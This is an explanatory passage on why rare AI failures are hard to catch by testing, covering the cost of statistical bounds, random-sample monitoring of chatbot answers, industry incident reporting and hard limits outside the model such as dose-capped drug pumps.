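Some failures are too rare for any test to find, though chat models can be tested for rarer failures than one might expect. Three million runs without a failure would put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, at a cost of about $72,000. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would cost $72 million. Long before testing reached that scale, however, the grader's errors would outnumber the real failures, and the prompts would no longer resemble what customers ask.

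The results also depend on assumptions that the runs can't test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates for how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. It warns that people may misuse them as unconditional claims of safety, even though the certified number can change substantially if the assumptions change.

Monitoring in use can find some of what testing misses. In the earlier example, a service gives a million answers a day, ten of them bad. If reviewers read 1,000 random answers each day, they have a 1% chance of seeing a failure on any given day and a 97% chance of seeing at least one within a year. By then, about 3,650 people will have received a bad answer. Random sampling is too slow on its own, so the company also needs automatic checks on every answer and an easy way for customers to report problems. Anthropic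 already keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

Princeton's comment recommends a shared system for reporting incidents, like the one in American aviation, where pilots and others can report mistakes anonymously. A failure that one company sees once a year might occur every week across the industry. Trials with real users also help. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that adds them to ordinary model tests, because they can reveal effects nobody knew to look for.

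Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. That may be tolerable when a chatbot misquotes a fee and the company can refund the customer, but not when an agent controls a drug pump and the first failure could kill someone. If a harm is permanent and too rare to test for, the regulator has to rely on limits outside the model, such as a pump that can't deliver more than a safe dose whatever command the agent sends.
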